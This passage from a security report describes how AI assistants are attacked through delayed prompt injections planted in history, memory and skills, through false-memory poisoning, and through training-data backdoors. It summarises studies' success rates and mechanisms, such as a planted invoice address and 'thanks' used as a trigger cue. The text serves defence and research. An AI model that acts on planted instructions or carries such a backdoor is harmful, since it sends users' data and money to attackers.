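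The number of tries matters too. The best attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, but across four separate searches, at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker's task. The attacker's choice of model also matters. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the model writing the general-purpose attacks, success on Qwen3-4B rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. Profiles rarely mention which model the attacker uses, but they should include it under effort. It can change even if the operator does nothing, because a stranger with no new skills can use a better model next year.

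### The planter and the person who triggers the attack

Liu wrote and submitted the prompt himself when he attacked Bing Chat. In an indirect injection, a stranger plants the text and an employee triggers it, possibly weeks later if the assistant has a memory.

According to Pulipaka and colleagues, such a delayed attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. The attacker is absent from that conversation and can't see what else is in the memory, so he can only word the false memory to suit what the user is likely to ask about. This was often sufficient in the researchers' tests.

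A stranger might plant a note with an instruction for an AI assistant to send copies of invoices to a new address. If the assistant saves the note in March and an employee asks it in May to send invoices, the employee triggers the attack without doing anything wrong. An investigator who reads only the May log will find nothing that points to the stranger.

The planter and the person who triggers the attack may also have different permissions. A supplier who could edit a shared folder in March may have lost access in April, but the text they planted can still do damage in May. The first question in the profile is therefore who could write to a source when the content entered it, which a current list of permissions won't show. Watching users for suspicious behaviour doesn't help much either, since the user whose session goes wrong is usually the victim.

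Analysts who assume that an attacker can both access the training data and submit inputs to the finished model will miss attackers who can do only one. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 AI practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of cases, and in 4.7% of cases they could also submit inputs to the finished model.

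The lower figure applies to a backdoor (a hidden response to a chosen input) if the attacker has to supply that input. The higher figure applies if an ordinary user might supply it by accident, because the attacker then needs only access to the training data. The figures differ by about five respondents, so their exact sizes mean little, but the count can only go down when the same person must have access to the training data and also supply the input.

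Dolev and Yao's saboteur may also have to wait, because some moves work only if Alice starts a new conversation with Bob, which may never happen. Dolev and Yao still classed a protocol as insecure if such a move could break it. The firm is in a similar position with its assistant's memory, because it can't know what an employee will ask for in May.

### Worst case or weighted average

Dolev and Yao used worst-case design, which requires a system to withstand the most damaging thing an attacker could do. When no control prevents every loss, a worst-case designer picks the control whose largest possible loss is smallest. The alternative is to give each attacker profile a probability and pick the control with the lowest average loss.

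The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the firm will face one of its three senders next year and has to choose between two controls. Control A is a filter for known attack wording. Control B requires an employee to approve every outgoing email. The losses below are invented and measured in days of staff time.

| Control | One-off sender | Persistent sender | Rehearsed sender | Largest loss | Average loss with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
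|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2.2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A defender who designs for the worst case would choose B, because its worst-case value is 4 and A's is 10. If the defender used the weighted average instead, A would be the better choice, because its average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2.

The choice depends heavily on the rehearsed sender. Call the probability of facing that sender *p*, and keep the one-off sender twice as likely as the persistent one. Their probabilities are then 2(1 − *p*)/3 and (1 − *p*)/3, and control A's average loss is:

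1 × 2(1 − *p*)/3 + 2 × (1 − *p*)/3 + 10*p* = 4/3 + 26*p*/3

This equals B's loss of 4 when *p* is 4/13, or about 31%. Above that, B is better on average as well. So the firm doesn't need to know *p* exactly, only whether it is above or below 31%.

*p* may depend on which control the firm picks. If it installs the filter, copied attacks stop working, and the people who continue are the ones prepared to rehearse. A rise in *p* from 10% to 50% would increase A's average loss from 2.2 to about 5.7. The firm would then have chosen A using weights that were no longer correct once A was installed. B doesn't have this problem because its loss is the same for every sender.

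Attackers do adapt in this way. Rios Insua and colleagues describe fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to several smaller ones. The researchers also tested a spam filter against spammers who added a single word common in legitimate mail. The share of spam getting through rose from 19% to 50%, though the 50% figure varied widely between runs.

They propose adversarial risk analysis, in which the probability of each attack depends on the defence. It works roughly like this:

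1. For each possible defence, the defender describes the attacker's decision: what he could do, what he would know and what he would gain.
2. The defender puts probabilities on whatever she doesn't know, such as how much the attacker values each outcome.
3. A computer draws many sets of values from these probabilities and works out which attack would suit the attacker best in each case.
4. The defender uses the resulting frequencies as the probabilities of the attacks, and picks the defence that does best on average.

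Rios Insua and colleagues prefer this approach to standard game theory, which often assumes that each side knows what the other wants. They consider that assumption unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to hide what they want.

Adversarial risk analysis accounts for the shifting weights, but its second step requires information that an operator with unknown attackers lacks. Analysts with no evidence can assign equal probability to each possibility, but the answer will then depend a good deal on how they divided up the possibilities.

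Some attackers don't respond to the firm's choice of defence. Rios Insua and colleagues treat black-box attacks as a case in which neither side sees the other's decision, so the probability of an attack doesn't depend on the defence. This case includes the one-off sender and anyone who plants text on a public page for any agent that reads it. Weights for these attackers should be steadier. But if thousands of firms use the same filter, attackers would probably respond to it even if they had never heard of any particular firm.

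Worst-case design avoids probabilities, but if only one-off senders turn up, the firm spends four days instead of the one it would have spent with the filter. The result also depends on which profiles are on the list. Suppose the firm adds a sender who is good at talking employees into approving emails, and that it would lose 12 days to this sender under B and 10 under A. Worst-case design would then switch to A. In the original example, B still looks like the safer choice for an operator who can't identify its attackers, because the weights that favour A are least reliable for the sender who does the most damage. Calculating the 31% is still useful because it shows how wrong the weights would have to be to change the choice.

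### Do researchers assume too much access?

A firm that designs for the worst case could waste money defending against a very rare kind of attacker. Grosse and colleagues argue that academic profiles are often "too generous" to the attacker. They compared the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks on machine learning with what practitioners reported between April and July 2023.

In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could only submit inputs and see the outputs, and in another 25.1% they had no access at all. A white-box attacker needs access to the model and a way to submit inputs to fool a finished model, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. The figure rises to 34.6% for an attacker who doesn't need access to the model.

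Researchers also assumed that attackers could alter more data and make more queries than practice usually allows. Of 16 papers on data poisoning (placing hostile examples in training data), 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the data. By the survey's estimate, fewer than 11% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. Many black-box attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Rios Insua and colleagues likewise say that attackers, except perhaps insiders, almost never have perfect knowledge.

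The objection is a fair criticism of how researchers choose their test conditions, but a weaker argument for leaving attackers out of a threat model. Grosse and colleagues themselves found that the conditions for all six attacks exist in practice. They also warn that security assessments "should not rely on changeable configurations". They meant that researchers shouldn't count on unlimited queries, because an operator can easily impose a limit. But an operator can remove a limit just as easily, perhaps while fixing something else, so a threat model shouldn't depend on the limit either.

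Practitioners can only report the access they know about, and Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat may be higher. For example, an outsider might tamper with public data before a company collects it for training. Among their respondents who said outsiders couldn't access their company's training data, only 47.1% used no public data, and 10% took more than three-quarters of that data from public sources.

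The survey also provides little evidence about assistants like the firm's. Grosse and colleagues wanted people who worked directly with models or data, so they didn't send the questionnaire to anyone who worked only with a product such as ChatGPT. Most of their questions concern access to training data, models and queries. A stranger can write to the office assistant without any of this access, because it is meant to read emails from strangers.

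A team can take the objection seriously and still keep the strong profiles. It can use the map to identify what strangers can write, and base the number of tries on limits it has checked and intends to keep. Whether to include a white-box attacker depends on the model. If the firm runs a model with public weights, the team has to include one, since anybody can download the weights. If the firm uses a commercial model with secret weights, the team could reasonably give that attacker a low priority, but it should record the assumption that the supplier keeps the weights secure.

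## Attacks planted in context, memory and skills

The invoice attack, which a stranger plants in March and an employee triggers in May, goes through four steps:

1. Planting. The employee asks the assistant to summarise an email. The email includes a passage in which the stranger presents a new address for invoices as something worth remembering.
2. Survival. The assistant saves the address to the employee's memory and gives a correct summary. The employee closes the session, and the email drops out of the context.
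3. Trigger. In May the employee asks the assistant to send out the month's invoices. The program looks for relevant notes, finds the one about the address and copies it into the context.
4. Effect. The assistant sends the invoices, with a copy to the stranger.

Planted content can also survive outside memory. If the employee had kept one conversation open since March, the email itself would still be in its history. An assistant that can edit its own skills might have written the address into the skill it uses for invoices. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) treat all of these as a single pattern, which they call a sleeper attack.

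A trigger can be an ordinary request, but Matsuoka lists others, including a rare phrase, a combination of topics, a date and the presence of a certain tool. Some depend on what has built up over several turns of a conversation. A team can't test for all of them, because there are too many combinations and many arise only inside a particular system. He also points out that a trigger does nothing without the planted content, so an email that sets off one firm's assistant may be harmless at another.

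### Why neither request looks like an attack

Li and colleagues define the attack in terms of interactions. An interaction is one user request together with everything the agent does to answer it. They write *h*ₜ for the record of interaction *t* and *s*ₜ for the persistent state during it. When the interaction ends, the system updates the state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

They set *U*(*h*ₜ) to 1 if the attacker achieves his objective during interaction *t*, and to 0 if he doesn't. In an ordinary injection, *U* is 1 for the same interaction in which the agent reads the hostile text. A sleeper attack has to meet two conditions:

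- *U*(*h*ₜ) = 0 for the planting interaction
- *U*(*h*ₜ₊ₖ) = 1 for an interaction *k* requests later

Under the first condition, the attacker gets nothing he ultimately wants while the agent is reading his text. Suppose the firm installs a monitor that examines one request at a time and raises an alarm when outside text leads to a harmful action. It raises no alarm in March, because that request contains outside text but no harmful action. It also misses the harmful action in May, because in that request the assistant has read only the employee's instructions and the employee's own memory.

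A check on single requests can still work if it flags every memory entry written while a stranger's email is in the context. Such a check would have caught something in March. *U* records only whether the attacker reached his final objective, so it counts saving the note as no harm, even though the note changes what the assistant will do in May. The check would still miss text that survives in the conversation history, because the program keeps that history without the assistant having to save anything.

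### Instructions that wait for a cue

The conversation history is the simplest place to hide a delayed instruction. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman et al., 2026) tested whether the delay itself helps the attacker, using 896 matched pairs of injections. The two injections in each pair had the same harmful goal, appeared in the same document and targeted the same tools, but one told the agent to act at once and the other told it to wait for a certain cue from the user.

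Every test had two turns. The user first asked for something harmless that made the agent read the document, then sent a harmless message containing the cue. The agents worked in a test environment with working tools for banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the harmful tool call.

| Model | Immediate instruction carried out (%) | Delayed instruction carried out (%) |
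|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 16.5 |

The extra turn doesn't explain the difference, because the immediate version got the same second message and no model ever carried out the attack after receiving it. Most of the delayed version's successes came after the cue, except on Llama-3.1-8B, which often acted on the first turn.

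Polite closing remarks such as "thanks" were the most effective cues. Grok-4.20 carried out 59.6% of the instructions set to trigger on one, but only 19.3% of those set to trigger on a verb describing a task. This suits an attacker who can't see the conversation, since many conversations end with some form of thanks. Szczepaniak and colleagues add that users probably pay least attention at that moment. They also suggest that an attacker could target one person or one kind of work with a narrower cue, but they did not test this.

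They conclude that the delayed form is most useful against well-trained models, which refuse the immediate form. The Grok-4.20 results fit this conclusion, but the two Qwen models also refused every immediate instruction and carried out only 2.1% of the delayed ones. A model's response to immediate injections therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how it will handle delayed ones.

Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, carried out none of the immediate instructions but 11.8% of the delayed ones, all on the second turn. This may be because the model had learned to resist instructions in new tool results, and by the second turn the hostile text was part of the conversation history.

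Six of the seven models in the main comparison were more than a year old when the researchers ran the tests in August 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The tests also stopped after two turns. In a longer conversation, the program might drop the instruction when it summarises the history, or the subject might change so much that the model ignores the instruction.

### Where planted content survives

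Li and colleagues compared conversation history, memory and skills as places to plant hostile text. They wrote 474 attack scenarios, such as unauthorised payments, stolen credentials and leaked personal data, and ran each in four ways, for a total of 1,896 cases. In the direct version, the attack was meant to take effect during the request that brought in the hostile text. In the other three, the text had to remain in the history, in memory or in a skill until the user made a second, harmless request.

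The attackers in the scenarios use three strategies. A planted instruction is hostile text that directs the agent to do something later. A planted question does the same, but first has the agent ask the user for a detail the attacker lacks, such as an account number. A corrupted fact replaces a saved value, such as the address for invoices, without leaving an instruction for later.

The table gives the mean success rate over seven models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets.

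| Strategy | Direct (%) | History (%) | Memory (%) | Skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 8.8 (3.1–24.1) | 27.0 (0.0–74.1) | 32.4 (3.7–80.2) | 39.2 (0.0–92.6) |
| Planted question | 0.5 (0.0–1.2) | 25.7 (0.0–63.0) | 31.5 (3.1–73.5) | 39.0 (3.1–74.1) |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1 (0.7–32.0) | 68.9 (44.7–94.7) | 40.7 (14.0–68.0) | 58.8 (11.3–100.0) |

The delayed versions did better on average in every row. The researchers' summary figures understate this because they average all four columns. For corrupted facts, the summary figure is 45.6%, but the three delayed versions alone average 56.1%. For planted instructions, the corresponding figures are 26.8% and 32.9%.

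Corrupted facts probably work best because the agent still does what the user asked. If an employee asks the assistant to send invoices, it sends them, but to the wrong address. In one simulated case, a user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The model used a product number supplied by the attacker and deleted the wrong product. In the direct version of this case, it had stopped to ask for confirmation. Qwen3.5-Flash was otherwise among the most resistant models. When the attacker's content was in the history, it followed 13.0% of planted instructions and no planted questions, but it acted on 80.0% of corrupted facts.

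Planted questions nearly always failed in the direct version, but the delay made them about as effective as planted instructions. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a hostile note in a skill for finding places. When the user asked for coffee shops, the agent first asked for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator. The user answered accurately without knowing what the details were for, and the agent gave the collaborator access to the repository before listing the coffee shops. The user in these tests was another language model, instructed to be generally cooperative, and a real employee might well question why the agent needed a repository name to find coffee shops.

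No single ranking of the models holds across the table. GPT-5.4 never followed instructions planted in the history, but it followed 34.6% of those in skills and 35.2% of those in memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 9.3% of those in the history and 92.6% of those in skills. Of the four sizes of Qwen3 tested, the largest had the highest attack success rate for all three strategies.

An agent can resist attacks without being less useful. Across all 1,896 cases, attacks succeeded in 55.6% of attempts against Gemini 3 Flash and 11.2% against Qwen3.5-Flash, while both models completed about two-thirds of the users' own tasks.

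In these tests, the second request came straight after the first. For corrupted facts, Li and colleagues also tried putting other harmless requests in between, for up to 20 interactions in all. Success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the fact was in the history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill. This is roughly what one would expect, because later requests pile up on top of an old message in the history, whereas an agent rereads a skill each time it needs it. A team that tests an attack only in the next request would conclude that history and skills are about equally risky, and would miss the difference that appears after more requests.

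The test agent was an easy target in some ways. It had standing instructions to call tools without asking the user about details and to review its whole memory at the start of every interaction, so it was unlikely to miss a planted entry. However, the attacks used one fixed template for each combination of strategy and state, and an attacker who adapted the text to the model might have done better. A language model simulated the tools, so the researchers could test harmful payments without making any.

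The researchers repeated part of the work in OpenCode, a real program for coding agents, with working file, database and web tools. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and in 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Corrupted facts again had the highest success rates, at 60.0% and 74.0% respectively. The weakness therefore also exists outside the simulation, though two models and one program are too few to show how common it is.

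### From a saved note to a harmful action

Pulipaka and colleagues measured separately how often assistants save a false memory, retrieve it and act on it, which shows where each system is weak.

The writing step used 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. The documents included news articles, court filings, code and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change what the assistant says, for example by inventing a favourite brand, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does, such as by making it upload files to a certain server. Every attack used the same template, which an automated search had produced, with a different false memory filled in each time.

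They tested one design in which the assistant's own model decides what to save, and another in which a separate program, called a memory manager, reads the conversation afterwards and decides. To test retrieval and use, they placed false memories in storage themselves and started new sessions. Half of the new tasks were related to the false memory. The table covers the goals aimed at an agent's actions.

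| Model | Saved, model decides (%) | Saved, manager decides (%) | Retrieved for a related task (%) | Acted on if retrieved, related task (%) | Acted on if retrieved, unrelated task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 98 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 96 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 94 | 60 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 59.0 | 95 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 95 | 82 | 12 |
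| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 95 | 80 | 11 |

Pulipaka and colleagues' detailed results show that once a false memory was retrieved, agents acted on it in 60–89% of related tasks. The retrieval rate for those tasks was 94–98%, although the paper gives it as 60–89% in one place.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the first step, saving only 6.5% of the false memories aimed at actions. When it saved nothing, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. When the other models saved nothing, they mostly gave no warning. But Sonnet acted on 60% of the false memories that the researchers had put in storage. It also saved 64.2% of the false memories aimed at what it says, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.5.

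A low score may only mean that the attack was poor. The researchers also tried a simpler method from earlier work, which puts the false memory in a made-up user review. GPT-5.4 saved 3.0% of the conversational memories planted this way, compared with 99.4% of those planted with the template from the search. A team that had tested only the simpler method would have thought GPT-5.4 was safe.

The program around the model also affects how many false memories are saved. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer when the researchers replaced the usual GPT-style prompts and document format with ones modelled on Claude or Gemini. A separate manager reads only the user's request and the assistant's reply, so the false memory must first appear in the reply and the manager must then decide to keep it. In a smaller comparison of five managers, the share saved ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini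 3.1 Flash-Lite. The figures in the table were produced with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so other managers would probably have saved less.

Retrieval depends even more on the design. The figures in the table come from a system in which a language model picks the relevant memories, and it picked the false ones for only 13–18% of unrelated tasks. A common alternative compares the wording of the request with each memory and always returns the closest few. When set to return the five closest, it returned false memories aimed at actions for 98–99% of unrelated tasks. Many assistants put every memory in the context, which makes retrieval certain.

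Agents still ignored most of the false memories that had nothing to do with the task. The dangerous ones could pass for useful background, such as a preference or a rule about how the user works. Agents also acted on the false memory far more often in server administration tasks (27 of 30) than in tasks involving social media (5 of 54).

Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated how often attacks completed the whole sequence from document to effect. For related tasks, the rates ranged across models from 3.0% to 66.0% when the goal was an action, and from 41.0% to 73.9% when it was a change in what the assistant said. For unrelated tasks, no model exceeded 5.0%.

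These rates depend partly on guesswork about commercial products, because the researchers rebuilt some of the makers' prompts from leaked copies. A language model judged whether each attack had worked, although it agreed with human judges in 97.5% of the cases about actions. The researchers gave the assistant only one hostile document per session, so an attacker who reached the same employee through several emails might succeed more often.

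### The chance of success over several sessions

Suppose that the assistant saves the stranger's note with probability 0.9, retrieves it in a given later session with probability 0.6, and acts on a retrieved note with probability 0.7. These numbers are invented. The chance that the attack succeeds in one later session is:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, or about 38%

The stranger needs only one success, so the chance grows with the number of sessions. It would be a mistake to treat five sessions as five separate chances of 38%, which gives 91%. The assistant either saved the note in March or it didn't, and if it didn't, no number of later sessions will help the stranger. The 0.9 therefore counts once. A saved note takes effect in a given session with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and fails with probability 0.58. Over five independent sessions, the chance of at least one success is:

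0.9 × (1 − 0.58⁵) = 0.84, or about 84%

It can never rise above 90%, however long the note stays in memory.

The 84% is doubtful because the sessions probably aren't independent. They share the same note, the same model and the same employee, whose work may or may not involve invoices. Suppose that half the staff handle invoices in every session, and that the note takes effect in 84% of those sessions. The other half never touch an invoice. The average over all staff is still 42% per session, but the chance for a randomly chosen employee over five sessions is now:

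0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.16⁵) = 0.45, or about 45%

Nearly all the risk falls on people who handle invoices, and extra sessions add almost nothing for anyone else.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that treating repeated attempts as independent can underestimate or overestimate an attack's success. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved the planted content but the first trigger failed, they sent another harmless trigger in a new session. This raised the share of saved attacks that eventually succeeded from 41.0% to 85.6% for instructions planted in memory, where two independent tries would have given about 65%. For instructions planted in skills, the share rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%, compared with 47% for independent tries. The comparison is rough because starting a new session may itself have changed the odds.

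So a team shouldn't extrapolate a single test result to a year of use. It could instead estimate the risk for each group of employees, based on how often they do tasks that would trigger the attack. It also shouldn't assume that an attack has failed for good because the first trigger did nothing. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-Plus, most of the instructions planted in memory that failed at first worked on the second try, without any new action by the attacker.

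### Cases in deployed products

Researchers have shown delayed attacks on many commercial products. In August 2026, Szczepaniak and colleagues ran trials on nine, eight of them coding agents. The nine included OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Assistant. The researchers put hostile text in the introductory file of a code repository, had the agent read the repository, and then sent a harmless message containing the cue. A trial counted as a success if data they had planted reached a server they controlled.

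Delayed instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, while immediate ones succeeded in at most 3%. Half the delayed attacks on Google Assistant worked, and their effects included operating smart-home devices and deleting calendar events.

Each product had only 30 trials of each kind, so the margins of error are wide. The measured rate for Codex was 43%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Several of the agents ran on small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger models may give different results. The researchers also acknowledge that a better-written immediate attack might have narrowed the gap. Each trial took place within a single conversation, so the study did not test attacks through memory.

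Pulipaka and colleagues tested memory on live products by hand, through the ordinary web pages. ChatGPT saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude in 24 and Kimi in 22. These figures overstate the risk, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments. That explains how Claude Sonnet 4.6 could save nearly everything here after saving only 6.5% of the false memories aimed at actions in the main test. The manual tests show that results from the simulated assistants carry over to real ones, but not how often an attack on a real one would succeed.

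Szczepaniak and colleagues cite two earlier examples of such attacks, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed in 2024. In one, he planted instructions in Google's Gemini that made the assistant use a tool at a later point. In the other, he injected content into ChatGPT's memory. Each disclosure demonstrated a single attack, so neither gives a success rate.

Matsuoka's evidence grades help separate these cases. Level A covers attacks that researchers build and measure under controlled conditions. Level B covers security-relevant behaviour in an unmodified real product. Level C requires a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, such as damage to a real system. Both sets of product trials used researchers' own attacks, so they fall short of level C regardless of their success rates.

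Pulipaka and colleagues cite two industry reports as showing that memory poisoning is practical in realistic settings. A 2025 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers malicious web pages that corrupt an agent's memory. A 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender researchers covers recommendations planted in assistants' memory so that they persist.

Planted recommendations are a likely use of the technique because the attacker doesn't have to steal anything or get an agent to use a tool, and a business that wants customers has an obvious reason to try. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, commercial goals were among the easiest to get into memory. Once stored, a false preference for a product or brand influenced 41.5% of later conversations on average, more than any other kind of false memory aimed at what the assistant says. An employee who asks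 for a supplier and gets a sensible-looking name has no particular reason to check the assistant's memory.

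## Attacks planted in training data

A stranger's text can affect the office assistant's model before the firm starts using it. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the text in a huge collection of documents, largely from the public web. In post-training, they use smaller sets of examples, usually chosen by them, to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests.

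A comment that someone posts on a website today could reach the assistant in four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, copies the page with the comment on it.
2. The people who assemble the dataset filter the copies and remove duplicates, but the comment survives.
3. A developer trains a model on the dataset, and the comment shifts the weights slightly.
4. The firm switches its assistant to the new model, perhaps a year later.

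Posting a comment in order to change a model that trains on it is data poisoning. The poster doesn't need to know how the developer trains the model, or even which developer will use the comment. But he gets few tries, and he can't see whether one worked until somebody releases the model.

### Behaviour that appears only under a trigger

The poster's usual aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only under a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it with a formula. Write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model produces output *y* when it receives input *x*, and *T* for the trigger. A model with a backdoor follows one of two rules:

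- *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵗ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*
- *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵇ(*y* | *x*) if it doesn't

Here *p*ᵇ is the model's baseline behaviour and *p*ᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger, in which case it switches to the attacker's behaviour. Almost no inputs contain the trigger, so a buyer who tries the model on ordinary tasks will see nothing wrong.

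Matsuoka widens the formula to cover a whole agent. In his version, the trigger is a condition on the combination of the current input, the surroundings (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), the memory, and the program around the model. So testing a model in a chat window can't show how it will behave inside the office assistant, where the surroundings, memory and program are different.

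The simplest trigger is a fixed string of characters, and most experiments use one. *Lethe* (2025), a proposal for removing backdoors, also describes attacks triggered by several strings appearing together, or by a topic or writing style. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, can also be the trigger.

### Getting hostile text into a dataset

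Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this, starting with datasets of captioned images. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses, so everyone who trains on one has to download the images again. If a website's domain has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses, much as researchers did with Salesforce's expired domain. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

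The researchers bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on that copy. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

Carlini and colleagues' second attack concerned Wikipedia, which many text datasets include. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a hostile edit that is live when the snapshot reaches its article stays in that snapshot. The snapshots visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to be captured. The researchers made no edits, but they estimated from the public edit history that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the documents in the English edition. They acknowledge that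 bans and limits on editing would probably have kept a real attacker well below that. They also searched two image datasets for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none.

An attacker who can post on other people's pages doesn't need Wikipedia or an expired domain to plant text in training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public discussion interfaces as a route into training data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, and developed a method for estimating how much planted text remains after crawling and filtering. The estimate matters because an attacker who needs a certain number of documents in the final dataset may have to post many more.

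### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. On this assumption, most attackers would be unable to poison larger models, which train on more text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

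The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest.

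Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but doesn't steal anything. They chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they did not test whether it would survive post-training. Their other pretraining backdoor switched the model's language from English to German. They did use fine-tuning to create a harmful backdoor, with a trigger that made the model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But the attacker has to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which is harder for a stranger than posting on the web.

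### Backdoors that make an agent act

Two studies from autumn 2026 extend the work to agents. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor was a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even though poisoned examples made up as much as 49% of the data in the failed runs. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than the earlier figure of 250.

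In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the case that Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, and the other was a kind of file path that could already exist on the victim's machine.

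When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command for 92.7% of requests containing the file path and 10.5% of those containing the rare string. A request counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance on a single attempt is lower. Post-training did not remove the backdoor. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, and its success rate rose once the model had learned the format of a conversation, so a check before post-training could have missed it. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests.

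The file path is the more worrying trigger because the victim supplies it, so the attacker needs no access to the finished system.

But 0.1% of that dataset was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the rare string, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. With 50,000 documents, it did so for 0.8%. They trained only one model at each level, and they attribute the lower rate with more documents to chance.

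Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a given behaviour hardly changes with the size of the dataset. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size throughout, so their results neither test nor contradict that finding, but they do show that 250 documents are not always enough. Their documents were also much shorter, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 420,000 in the earlier study's 250. About the same amount of hostile text therefore produced a reliable backdoor in the earlier study and almost none in the later one, probably because running a command is harder to teach than producing gibberish and because the later study's backdoor had to survive post-training.

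Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. They expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but those models are far bigger than any they trained.

### A fixed count and a fixed percentage

Suppose one dataset has 10 million documents and another has a billion. The table compares an attack that needs 0.1% of a dataset's documents with one that needs 250 documents.

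| | 10 million documents | 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed at 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Documents needed at a fixed count | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the dataset that 250 make up | 0.0025% | 0.000025% |
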